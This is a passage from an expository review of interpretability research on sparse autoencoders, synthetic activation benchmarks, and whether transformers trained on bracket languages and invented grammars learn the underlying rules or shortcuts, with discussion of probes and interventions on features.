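Testing a sparse autoencoder requires known features, and InterpBench's small models have too few of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a network and generate the activations directly. Their standard version has 16,384 features, each represented by a random direction in 768 dimensions. For every example, a program chooses which features are active, about 34 on average, and adds them up:

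activation = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here d is a feature's direction, c is its strength in this example (zero if it is inactive) and b is a constant. There are many more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Many also belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as every golden retriever is also a dog.

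Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder, each with room for 4,096 features. They matched each learned feature with the closest true one and calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if the two are active in exactly the same examples. The best type averaged about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information for a better result. The comparison is demanding because autoencoders receive no correct answers and these had room for only a quarter of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that autoencoders for language models are also too small for all the features, and that a good design should work well despite this.

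Another type, the matching pursuit autoencoder, picks features one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations best but was poor at finding the true features. When the researchers used fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstructions improved but the features it learned matched the true ones less closely. In a language model, where nobody knows the true features, researchers could have taken the better reconstructions as a sign that the learned features had improved too.

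Chanin later used the same generator to test the measures in *SAEBench* on 35 trained autoencoders, some deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from the true features. A sound measure should give better autoencoders higher scores, but at some settings the spurious correlation removal measure gave them lower scores. Chanin could not test description scores this way because the artificial features have no meaning to describe.

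These activations also cannot show whether a network uses a feature, since no network produces them or takes them as input. Their realism is hard to judge because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, and some may not correspond to single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see the benchmark as a test under favourable conditions, so a method that fails it is unlikely to work on real models. They also found several patterns familiar from language models, such as autoencoders that learn good features but reconstruct poorly. This is encouraging, but activations with a different structure might produce the same patterns.

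### A language model with readable neurons

The Sparse Transformer, in which Korznikov and colleagues found the circuit for "eat", processes real text but has known units. They trained 35 versions on children's stories, pairing each of seven network widths with four limits on the number of active neurons and with no limit. In the main version, at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward network can be active at a time. Each active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to the network's output, so the researcher knows exactly which lists make up every output.

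Sparse autoencoders are designed to find sums of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the outputs of a single layer and gave it the correct number of features and active features. The average similarity between a neuron's list and the closest learned feature was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the feed-forward network's output from its input, reached 0.709. It still scored higher when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them, so its advantage didn't depend on having the same form as the network it imitated.

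The neurons' meanings are less certain than their contributions, because Korznikov and colleagues had to work out the meanings after training. They used description scores, as Heap and colleagues did for features. The main version scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The researchers also examined 20 neurons by hand, and all responded to something recognisable, such as loud noises or the moral of a story. An untrained sparse model would be another useful comparison, since features from random networks can also score highly.

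The circuits, which had a median of 12 neurons, were also found rather than known in advance. If another method found different neurons, researchers could not use the testbed to determine which circuit was correct.

When the units are known, researchers can study how neurons come to respond to unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward network with only 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the new network drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and one combined original neurons related to body parts, verbs and expressions of time.

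The Sparse Transformer is more realistic than a compiled program because it learned from natural language, but it has only five layers and its training text was simple. The limit on active neurons also makes it unlike most language models, so methods that assume only a few units are active may do better on it than on an ordinary model.

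## Do transformers learn the grammar that generated their data?

Like Reber's participants, a transformer that does well on an invented grammar might have learned the rules, frequent fragments, or some other method that happens to give the right answers. Many studies of this question use brackets because researchers can easily work out what each kind of learner would do with them.

### Three ways to close a bracket

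A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested bracket strings. With round and curly brackets, ({}) belongs to the language but ({)} does not, because its brackets close in the wrong order. A bounded Dyck language also has a maximum depth, which is the number of brackets that may be open at once.

The textbook method for matching brackets uses a stack, a list that changes only at one end. The program adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears, so the last bracket on the list is always the one that must be closed next. A simpler program might only count how many round and how many curly brackets are open. A trigram model predicts each symbol from the two before it, based on what followed that pair in training.

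Suppose the string is ({()}) and the maximum depth is four. An opening bracket could come next at every point below, so the table lists only what else each method allows.

| String so far | Stack | Two counters | Trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({ | } | ) or } | } |
| ({() | } | ) or } | ) or } or the end |
| ({()} | ) | ) | ) or } or the end |
| ({()}) | the end | the end | ) or } or the end |

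After `({()`, the stack gives the right answer, a closing curly bracket. A model that used only the last three symbols, `{()`, would also predict the curly bracket, but it would fail after `{()()`. Any number of finished pairs can come between a bracket and its partner, so no fixed number of symbols is always enough.

With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, there are only 31 possible stacks, including the empty one, so one could draw this language as a finite-state grammar with one state for each stack. The depth limit also affects what transformers can do. In 2021, Yao and colleagues showed that two layers are enough for Dyck languages of bounded depth. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) cites arguments from 2020 that transformers cannot learn Dyck languages with more than one bracket type, but the theoretical argument concerned strings of unlimited length.

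### Good solutions without stack-like attention

In 2020 Ebrahimi and colleagues reported attention heads that focused on the last unclosed bracket, which is the item that would be at the top of a stack. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues proved that a network can handle brackets well without such heads.

Their main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. It says what the second layer's attention must be like if the network is to predict as well as possible on strings of any length. A finished pair has no effect on what may come next, so its two brackets must cancel out:

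contribution of the opening bracket + contribution of its closing bracket = 0

The proof works by inserting the same finished pair into a string repeatedly. If each copy left a small remainder, the remainders would add up until they obscured which bracket is still open, and the network would make mistakes on long enough strings. Conversely, if the attention weights allow finished pairs to cancel, one can choose the rest of the network so that it predicts perfectly.

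Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every earlier symbol the same weight. Take ({() again. The first layer labels the brackets, in order, as round opening at depth 1, curly opening at depth 2, round opening at depth 3 and round closing at depth 3. With equal weights, the last two cancel in the sum, which leaves the round bracket at depth 1 and the curly one at depth 2. The feed-forward network can then pick the deeper one and predict a curly closing bracket. The transformer keeps all the information a stack would hold, although its attention pattern carries no information about the brackets. The theorem is therefore an argument against inferring the algorithm from the attention pattern, but it leaves open whether the network has learned the rule.

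The assumptions are fairly strong. The first layer already computes the depth, the error measure is squared error instead of the usual one, and the perfect network that Wen and colleagues construct needs a six-layer feed-forward network after its attention. They argue that a less restricted first layer would only add more solutions. Many solutions would then still exist, but other networks need not obey the cancellation condition. A second theorem shows that the condition still holds approximately when strings have limited length and the network is only nearly perfect.

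A third result is that removing weights from a sufficiently large random transformer can, with high probability, make it imitate any given smaller one. Two networks made this way can behave differently even if the weight matrix a researcher chooses to inspect is identical in both. Wen and colleagues call a method "myopic" if it examines individual components, such as one head's attention or one weight matrix, without considering the whole network. They say their results don't contradict research that tries to work out complete circuits.

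Training might still favour stack-like solutions, so Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. The networks predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. The researchers compared the patterns from 40 random starts on one string by adding up the squared differences. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 with positional information and 2.27 without it, against 2.85 for random attention. It fell to 0.24 with a first layer like the one in the theorem and one particular encoding of type and depth. Attention patterns therefore varied most outside the theorem's conditions, although other encodings and learning rates also gave different patterns within them.

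A score of 97 per cent is not decisive evidence that the transformers learned the grammar. In strings generated this way, roughly five in eight closing brackets come directly after the bracket they close. A model that got these right and guessed between the two bracket types for the rest would score about 81 per cent. A model that looked back five symbols would score about 91 per cent. The transformers did better than either, but a model that memorised longer fragments could have matched them.

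The networks were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty that applied whenever inserting matched pairs at the front of a string changed the network's later predictions. The penalty made pairs cancel more exactly and improved accuracy on long strings, as the theory predicts.

It is still unclear how closely trained networks resemble the ones that theorists build. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers for grammars with limited nesting, but says that closing the gap between constructed and trained networks remains a central challenge.

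### Correct answers by a shorter route

A network can also follow a rule exactly without working through the string in order. Liu, Ash and colleagues studied this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). Automata are machines that move from state to state as they read symbols, like the finite-state grammars in the human experiments. One of the simplest has two states, odd and even, and changes state whenever it reads a 1. A recurrent network can update the state after every symbol, but a transformer has too few layers to use one for each symbol of a long string.

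A transformer can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s without processing it one symbol at a time. In a single layer, attention can average over the whole string to find the number of 1s, and the feed-forward network can then work out whether that number is odd. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. These shortcuts give correct answers, unlike the first-letter cues that people used in artificial grammar experiments.

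"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut. Each symbol has a fixed effect on every possible state, so a network can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, until one remains. A string of 100 symbols takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps. For a large class of automata, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the string.

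In experiments with 19 automata and strings of 100 symbols, the best of 20 trained networks exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every automaton. N-grams can't explain this result on the parity task, because the digits were random and a model that ignores even one of them can do no better than guess.

But the networks had not learned the rule in a form that worked on all inputs. They became less accurate when the proportion of ones changed, and they failed on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training. A string of 100 random binary digits seldom has more than 65 ones, so a network that learned which counts are odd had little chance to learn whether 80 or 90 is. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings, including Dyck strings, whereas a recurrent network remained perfect. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by having the transformer write out the states one by one and rely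 mostly on recent symbols.

The researchers did not claim to know which shortcuts the networks had found. The failures on rare counts are consistent with a network that counts, but this evidence is behavioural, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

### Grammatical structure in the activations

Other researchers have looked for the grammar's hidden symbols inside the network. In a context-free grammar, a rule replaces a hidden symbol with several others, perhaps two or three, and this repeats until only visible symbols remain. The hidden symbols correspond roughly to phrases in a sentence.

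Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built seven such grammars that are hard to decipher. The hardest use only three visible symbols and produce strings of several hundred symbols. The same short run of symbols can come from different hidden symbols, so a reader has to consider much of the string to decide how to divide it. The usual method, dynamic programming, works out which hidden symbols could have produced each short stretch, then uses these results for longer ones. For example, if the first three symbols could form a B and the next three a C, and a rule turns A into B followed by C, then all six could form an A.

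After training on about 4.9 billion symbols, the better versions of GPT-2 could usually complete new strings from their first 50 symbols without breaking a rule. There were far too many possible strings for the networks to have memorised the answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained probes to predict the hidden symbols above each position. For the hardest grammar, probes on a version of the model whose attention accounts for the distance between symbols were 93 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the level of the hidden symbol. Probes on an untrained network were 45 to 71 per cent accurate. Information about a phrase was mostly available at its last symbol. Attention also tended to connect the ends of neighbouring phrases, after allowing for its general preference for certain distances. Dynamic programming needs such connections to combine its results for two adjacent stretches of symbols.

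A control from the same study weakens the attention evidence. One version of the network had fixed attention that gave equal weight to a set number of previous symbols, whatever the string was. Its probe accuracies on the hardest grammar were practically the same as those above. It also matched the true next-symbol probabilities better than the ordinary GPT-2 did, although the version with distance-based attention matched them best. Attention between phrase endings can therefore help, but a network can make the hidden symbols readable without it. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' result on equal attention.

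A harder test replaced 15 per cent of the symbols in the opening with random ones. Networks trained only on correct strings continued these openings grammatically about 30 per cent of the time. Including errors in the training data raised this to between 60 and 82 per cent, depending on the kind of error. Working around errors takes a skill beyond knowing the rules, and correct strings don't teach it, though someone who had learned the rules could probably cope with a few errors.

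Theory shows that such parsing is possible. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives an exact construction for transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, and cautions that being able to express a language is different from learning it. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) similarly points out that earlier studies showed that trained transformers approximate a parsing algorithm, but not how they learn it or how much data they need.

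### From fragments to larger structures

Networks often learn fragments first. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared language models' predictions during training with simple word statistics. The predictions first approached those based only on each word's frequency, then those based on the previous word, and later moved away from both. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a small language model came closest to bigram predictions after about 900 training steps. Over the next 5,600 steps, it became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens.

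A network can remain at one of these stages for a long time. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a simplified transformer on a task that required trigrams. Its error stayed level for long periods between sudden drops, and during the last drop an attention head began attending to the symbol two places back. Solutions that use shorter fragments are nearly stationary points, where small changes to the weights hardly reduce the error, so training moves away from them slowly.

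These studies mostly cover only fragments of a grammar. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) tracked transformers as they progressed from learning trigrams to learning the whole grammar. The grammar has eight symbols at each level, and randomly chosen rules turn each hidden symbol into two or three symbols of the next level. Three rounds produce a string of 8 to 27 visible symbols. The network receives all but the last symbol and has to predict it.

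Because the rules are random, Parley could calculate how well a trigram model would do on average. The test used only strings in which every rule had produced three symbols. If v is the number of symbols at each level and f is the share of possible combinations that the grammar allows, the average error of a trigram model trained on mixed strings is about

ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

With v = 8 and f = 1/4, this is 1.21, equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely symbols. The second term arises because the last three symbols may belong together, or the first of them may belong to an earlier group. A model that could detect that they belonged together would have an error of only ln(vf), or 0.69, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely symbols.

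The transformers' error levelled off near the first value, later reached the second, and then fell to the errors that Parley had calculated for a predictor that uses two or three levels of rules. Probes could read the hidden symbols in the same order, starting with the one above the group just before the last. The network needs this symbol to resolve the ambiguity. The higher symbols became readable at the stages that depended on them.

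In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the highest hidden symbol became readable around the middle layer, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last symbol. Parley compares this to the inside–outside algorithm, which first builds possible phrases and then uses the rest of the string to rule out wrong ones. When all the training strings had the same tree shape, a three-layer network did not need the second phase. The network's organisation therefore depended on how varied the training strings were, much as people in Meulemans and Van der Linden's experiments relied on different cues after studying more strings.

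The final error is good evidence against a trigram explanation. It is also hard to attribute to memory, since there were about 10,000 trillion possible strings of the tested shape and only about one training string in 8,000 had that shape. The comparison with inside–outside is less certain, because Parley read the activations without changing them. But reading whole activations avoids the objection to inspecting single heads.

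*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained 100 transformers on an artificial language with categories at three levels. The transformers learned the most general categories first and the most local ones last. The order probably depends on which patterns are strongest in the data. Parley's grammar makes nearby symbols the most strongly related, so learning local relations first is to be expected there.

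### Keeping track of a hidden state

The symbols a probabilistic grammar has produced so far may not determine which hidden state the grammar is in. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state given those symbols. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained to predict the next symbol will represent these probabilities in its activations.

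Take a process with two states, A and B. From A, it produces either a 0 and stays in A or a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always produces a 1 and returns to A. Between two 0s there is therefore always an even number of 1s. Let b be the probability that the process is in B. A 0 can come only from A and leaves the process there, so b becomes 0. After a 1, the rules of probability give

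new b = ((1 − b) / 2) / ((1 − b) / 2 + b) = (1 − b) / (1 + b)

In the long run, the process is in B a third of the time, so b starts at 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, b rises to 1/2, and after another 1 it falls back to 1/3. A single 0 removes the uncertainty. After 0111 the process must be in B, so the next symbol is certain to be a 1. After 01111 it is in A, so the probability of a 1 is only 1/2. A model that receives only the last three symbols gets 111 in both cases, so its best estimate of the probability of a 1 is 3/4 each time.

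Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three states and looked for a linear function that maps its activations to the correct belief states. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. The function recovered this fractal from new activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which string, the shape collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artifact of the method.

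That process has the same limitation as the example with A and B. Its belief states and next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so the network might represent only the probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). The match with belief states appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers.

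Somebody had already built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without representing belief states linearly, so the trained network need not have represented them that way. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the network uses these representations to update its belief states. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), interprets attention as the operation that moves information between positions to build the belief states.

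### Telling the explanations apart

Carefully chosen strings can distinguish between several explanations at once. The strings `({()()` and `{(()()` contain the same brackets and have the same last four symbols. A model that looks back at most four symbols, or one that only counts open brackets of each type, must therefore make the same prediction for both. But the first string needs a curly closing bracket next and the second a round one, so a model that scores above 50 per cent on such pairs must have kept track of the order. Adding more completed pairs to the end of both strings rules out longer n-grams too. The test does not rule out the shortcuts of Liu and colleagues, which compute the right answer in a different way.

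Poor results on longer strings suggest that a model relies on familiar positions or counts, but good results don't rule out n-grams unless matching brackets are also far apart. A model that looks back five symbols would be right about as often on a string of 500 brackets as on one of 27, because most brackets would still be close to their partners. Transformers have often had trouble with longer strings, and *Stack Attention* (2023) found serious problems with them in several context-free languages. Strings with deeper nesting are a stronger test, since they can require stacks that never occurred in training.

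Few studies of hidden structure explicitly compare their models with n-grams. Parley did calculate the errors of trigram models, but Allen-Zhu and Li's main baseline was an untrained transformer, and Shai and colleagues used shuffled belief states and next-symbol probabilities. Liu and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks, and Wen and colleagues compared attention patterns with random ones.

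Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did include such a baseline in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models received no further training and had to work out each process from the prompt. After 15,000 letters, probes on the best layer could read the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

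The models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, though on one process it matched a predictor that uses eleven. Balcells and colleagues found that its activations often contained enough information for more accurate predictions than it made. But probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, so part of their success didn't require the model to follow the hidden process. For most processes, the probes did better on the real sequences, by an amount that roughly followed the theory.

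Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implies, whereas inserting a random one did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give. However, a belief state also determines the probabilities of the next letter, and changing the representation of those probabilities alone might have been enough to shift the predictions. In a further experiment, they changed the belief state without changing those probabilities. They could still detect the change in later layers, but it is unresolved whether the change affects predictions beyond the next letter.

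These interventions are also uncommon in research on natural language. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntactic knowledge in transformers and found that 19 per cent used such interventions.

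## Does the model use the features that a method finds?

Interventions matter because a feature can closely match a grammatical property and still have no influence on the model's output. Suppose a feature is active whenever the current word is an adjective. Later layers may use it to predict a noun, or they may use the same information from another source instead. The match shows only that the activations contain the information, as a successful probe would.

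Similarly, people who can say which letter pairs they have seen don't necessarily use that memory to judge new strings, as Knowlton and Squire's results with amnesic patients suggested. Psychologists can't remove a memory to test whether a person uses it, but researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and running the network again.

### Features in models of three invented languages

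In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three languages. The first consisted of nested brackets of two types, with no depth limit. The second consisted of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before the expressions it applies to. The third was a small fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words in each. All the models produced valid strings more than 99 per cent of the time.

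The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 features on the first layer's output. They inspected the features by hand, guessed what each one represented, and calculated how strongly its activity correlated with that guess.

In the arithmetic language, a reader can count the expressions that are still missing. The count starts at 1, and a symbol that applies to n expressions adds n − 1 to it, so a digit subtracts 1. For example, if an operator that needs two expressions is followed by an operator that needs one and then the digits 7 and 4, the count rises to 2, stays at 2, falls to 1 after the 7 and reaches 0 after the 4. One feature was active only when the count was 1 (correlation 0.972). In the other languages, one feature marked adjectives (0.985) and another marked a nesting depth of 11 or more (0.924).

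The autoencoders' performance depended heavily on how the researchers trained them. The table shows how often the models still produced valid strings when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the original activations.

| Training method | Brackets | Arithmetic | English-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of active features | 49.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| The same, with inputs and reconstructions rescaled | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
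| Penalty on total feature activity | 0.01% | 33.3% | 0.3% |

Each figure is an average over autoencoders of different sizes and strictness, so some autoencoders in a group with a low average may still have succeeded. Menon and colleagues write that autoencoders trained with the penalty consistently failed to find interpretable features. But their list includes an interpretable feature from one of these autoencoders, which marked the last symbol of an arithmetic expression with a correlation of 0.984.

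### What happened when the researchers changed the features

Menon and colleagues tested whether the arithmetic model used the feature for one missing expression. They gave the model unfinished expressions and fixed the feature at its maximum value, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. If the model relied on the feature, a high value might have made it stop after one more expression. In the four examples they report, the model needed to add four, one, two and eight more expressions, and it added exactly that many whatever the feature's value.

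They also fixed the adjective feature at 11 different values while the English-like model generated sentences. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, so a high value should have produced more nouns. But the mix of words and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed.

The arithmetic result is the less surprising of the two. A new expression begins with the same probabilities whether one expression is missing or eight, so the model doesn't need this distinction to predict the next symbol. The prediction changes only when nothing is missing, because the string must then end. The feature for the last symbol would therefore have been a better test. The feature for a depth of 11 or more has the same weakness, since the bracket language has no depth limit.

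The adjective result is harder to dismiss, because the model must use the fact that a word is an adjective. But it doesn't have to use this particular feature. Fixing one feature leaves the others in place, and some of them may identify individual adjectives. The experiment shows that a correlation of 0.985 is not enough to predict what a feature does, but it doesn't show that the model ignores parts of speech.

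### Training features to have an effect

Menon and colleagues proposed adding a third term to the autoencoder's training, alongside the usual ones for accurate reconstruction and few active features. Let a and b be the lists of feature scores at two positions in the same string, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns feature scores into predictions. The new term is the average squared difference between

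g(λa + (1 − λ)b) and λg(a) + (1 − λ)g(b)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the training mixes the two lists equally and penalises the autoencoder unless the resulting prediction is halfway between the two original predictions. For b, the researchers chose the position whose feature scores were closest to a, so that the mixing made only small changes.

With this term, some features in the English-like model had the expected effects. Raising an adjective feature produced more nouns, and raising a verb feature produced fewer verbs. The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as the mix of words changed, but the intervention need not have damaged the model, because a model that treats every word as an adjective should put a noun after each one.

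The new term also limits what the autoencoder can find. It is zero for every mixture only if predictions change in proportion to the feature scores, so it favours features with simple, direct effects. The researchers found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which have the same possible successors wherever they occur. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, so the model has to attend to earlier words. In the bracket and arithmetic models, which have to keep track of earlier symbols, the new method found no interpretable features.

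It is also unclear whether the model normally uses the features that this method does find. The training rewards the autoencoder for finding ways to change the output, and a change can steer the model even if it never occurs in the model's ordinary operation.

### What each type of autoencoder can find

The type of autoencoder may explain some of these failures. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) later showed mathematically that each type can isolate only concepts arranged in a certain way among the activations.

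| Type | When a feature is active | Which concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Its score is above a threshold | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | Its score is among the k highest | Those that lie in different directions and need similar numbers of features |
| SpaDE | The activation is close to the feature's own point | Those that lie far enough apart |

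Suppose a network stores nesting depth as a position along a line. A ReLU feature can respond to every depth above 10 or every depth below 3, but it can't respond only to depth 5, because no single threshold separates 5 from both 4 and 6. TopK limits how many features can be active at once. If it allows eight, it can describe a concept that varies in six independent ways but will lose much of the detail in one that varies in 30.

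The researchers confirmed both problems on artificial clusters of points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features matched an easily separable cluster perfectly (F1 score of 1), but never scored above about 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. TopK explained 80 per cent of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

They designed SpaDE to avoid these problems. Its features are active near particular points, and their scores add up to 1, so any number of features can share the total. They trained all four types on transformers that had learned Menon and colleagues' English-like grammar. The parts of speech differed in how many dimensions they occupied, and TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct them well. ReLU and JumpReLU features matched the parts of speech less closely, and no single level of sparsity was best for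 every part of speech. SpaDE's best features reached an F1 score of 1.

Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE for the two properties they were testing. They don't claim that it is the best choice in general, and it can divide a concept into needlessly specific features. They suggest that mismatched assumptions may explain why Menon and colleagues' features had no effect, but the experiment on the English-like grammar measured only how well features matched parts of speech, and a feature with a perfect F1 score could still have no influence on the model's prediction of the next word.

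### Words in particular roles

Parts of speech are a fairly easy target because each word in the invented grammar belongs to only one. It is harder to represent who did what. "The chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef" contain the same words, so adding up one list of numbers per word would give the same total for both. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tests the idea that networks combine each word with its role before adding.

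In their account, each word and each role has a list of numbers. Multiplying each number in the word's list by each number in the role's list combines the two. If "chef" is (2, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), then "chef" as subject gives (2, 0, 1, 0) and "chef" as object gives (0, 2, 0, 1). Adding the lists for all the word-and-role pairs gives a list for the sentence, which a linear step converts into the network's activation.

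The researchers used sentences of the form "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*", with 77 occupations and five verbs. This gave them 159 pairs of a word and its role, such as "actor" as subject, to check features against. For each pair, they calculated how often its feature was more active in a sentence containing the pair than in one without it, which would be 50 per cent by chance. Ordinary TopK autoencoders scored from 73 to 98 per cent on six language and embedding models. Autoencoders that received the correct pairs during training scored at least 97 per cent.

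The lowest score, 73 per cent, came from the features of an autoencoder for the embedding model ModernBERT. The features of the autoencoder that had received the correct pairs scored almost 100 per cent, although it reconstructed the activations less well (R² of 0.968 against 0.980). Good reconstruction is a poor guide to the quality of features here, as it was with synthetic activations.

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the pairs affect a model's behaviour. They gave language models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". Replacing an activation with the one from a sentence about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". They produced almost the same changes by instead applying the calculated difference between "actor" and "linguist" in the subject role. The effects of the two methods correlated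 at more than 0.999 across layers and word positions. This supports the account of words and roles, but Zhang and McCoy did not change the autoencoders' features themselves.

The sentences used to score the features also have a problem familiar from the human experiments, which is that the subject is always the second word. A feature for "actor" as subject would get the same score as a feature for "actor" as second word. Passive sentences would distinguish these features, since "the student will be seen by the actor" moves the actor to the end. The researchers chose a fixed sentence form so that they would know which concepts to expect, and left more varied structures to future work.

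### Nesting depth or the last two brackets?

Researchers are especially likely to confuse a simpler cue with the intended property when the two usually occur together, as chunk strength and grammaticality do. For example, a feature that seems to track nesting depth might track only the last two brackets, because two opening brackets in a row usually mean that the string is deeper than average.

Four pairs of round brackets can form 14 balanced strings. From the second bracket onwards, depth in these strings has a correlation of 0.67 with the number of opening brackets among the last two. A feature that tracked only those two brackets could therefore seem to represent depth fairly well. The correlation is lower in longer strings, so this cue is unlikely to explain Menon and colleagues' feature for a depth of 11 or more. A cue such as position in the string might still contribute, because no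 string can reach that depth before its eleventh bracket.

A researcher can separate depth from the last two brackets by crossing the two, as Knowlton and Squire crossed grammaticality and chunk strength. The strings below are all eight brackets long, so position can't distinguish them. Suppose the feature is meant to mark a depth of three or more.

| String so far | Depth | If the feature tracks depth | If it tracks two opening brackets in a row |
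|---|---|---|---|
| `(((())((` | 4 | Active | Active |
| `(((((())` | 4 | Active | Inactive |
| `()()()((` | 2 | Inactive | Active |
| `((()(())` | 2 | Inactive | Inactive |

The second and third strings distinguish the two explanations, but they don't rule out a feature that depends on brackets further back. The strings `((((()()` and `()((()()` rule out a feature that depends only on the last six brackets or fewer, because they differ only in their second bracket but have depths of 4 and 2.

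A feature might also count opening brackets and ignore closing ones. In strings of equal length, the deeper string always has more opening brackets, so distinguishing this feature from one that tracks depth requires strings of different lengths. For example, `((((` has four opening brackets and a depth of 4, while `()()()((` has five opening brackets but a depth of only 2.

Passing all these tests is much stronger evidence that a feature tracks depth, but the model may still not use the feature. To find out, the researcher needs a language in which depth affects the next symbol, such as one that allows at most six brackets to be open at once. If the model uses the feature, lowering it when six brackets are open should make another opening bracket more likely, while changing an unrelated feature by the same amount should not. If lowering the depth feature has no effect, the researcher can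 try changing several related features together before concluding that the model doesn't use depth.

### Single neurons as a baseline

An autoencoder is useful only if its features work better than a simpler alternative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probes that use autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Adding the autoencoder probes to the methods a researcher could choose from slightly lowered average accuracy under normal conditions and didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which autoencoder features separated geographical facts less well than single neurons did.

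Single neurons are an obvious baseline because they are part of the model and need no further training. Many researchers had dismissed them because a neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. A job that seems unrelated is often an extension of the first. For example, a neuron that detected "diy" came to respond to "do it yourself" as well.

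Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as one thing. The figure also doesn't show how much the model depends on each neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a different model, tested this directly by setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero for each token. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions depend mostly on the strongest activations.

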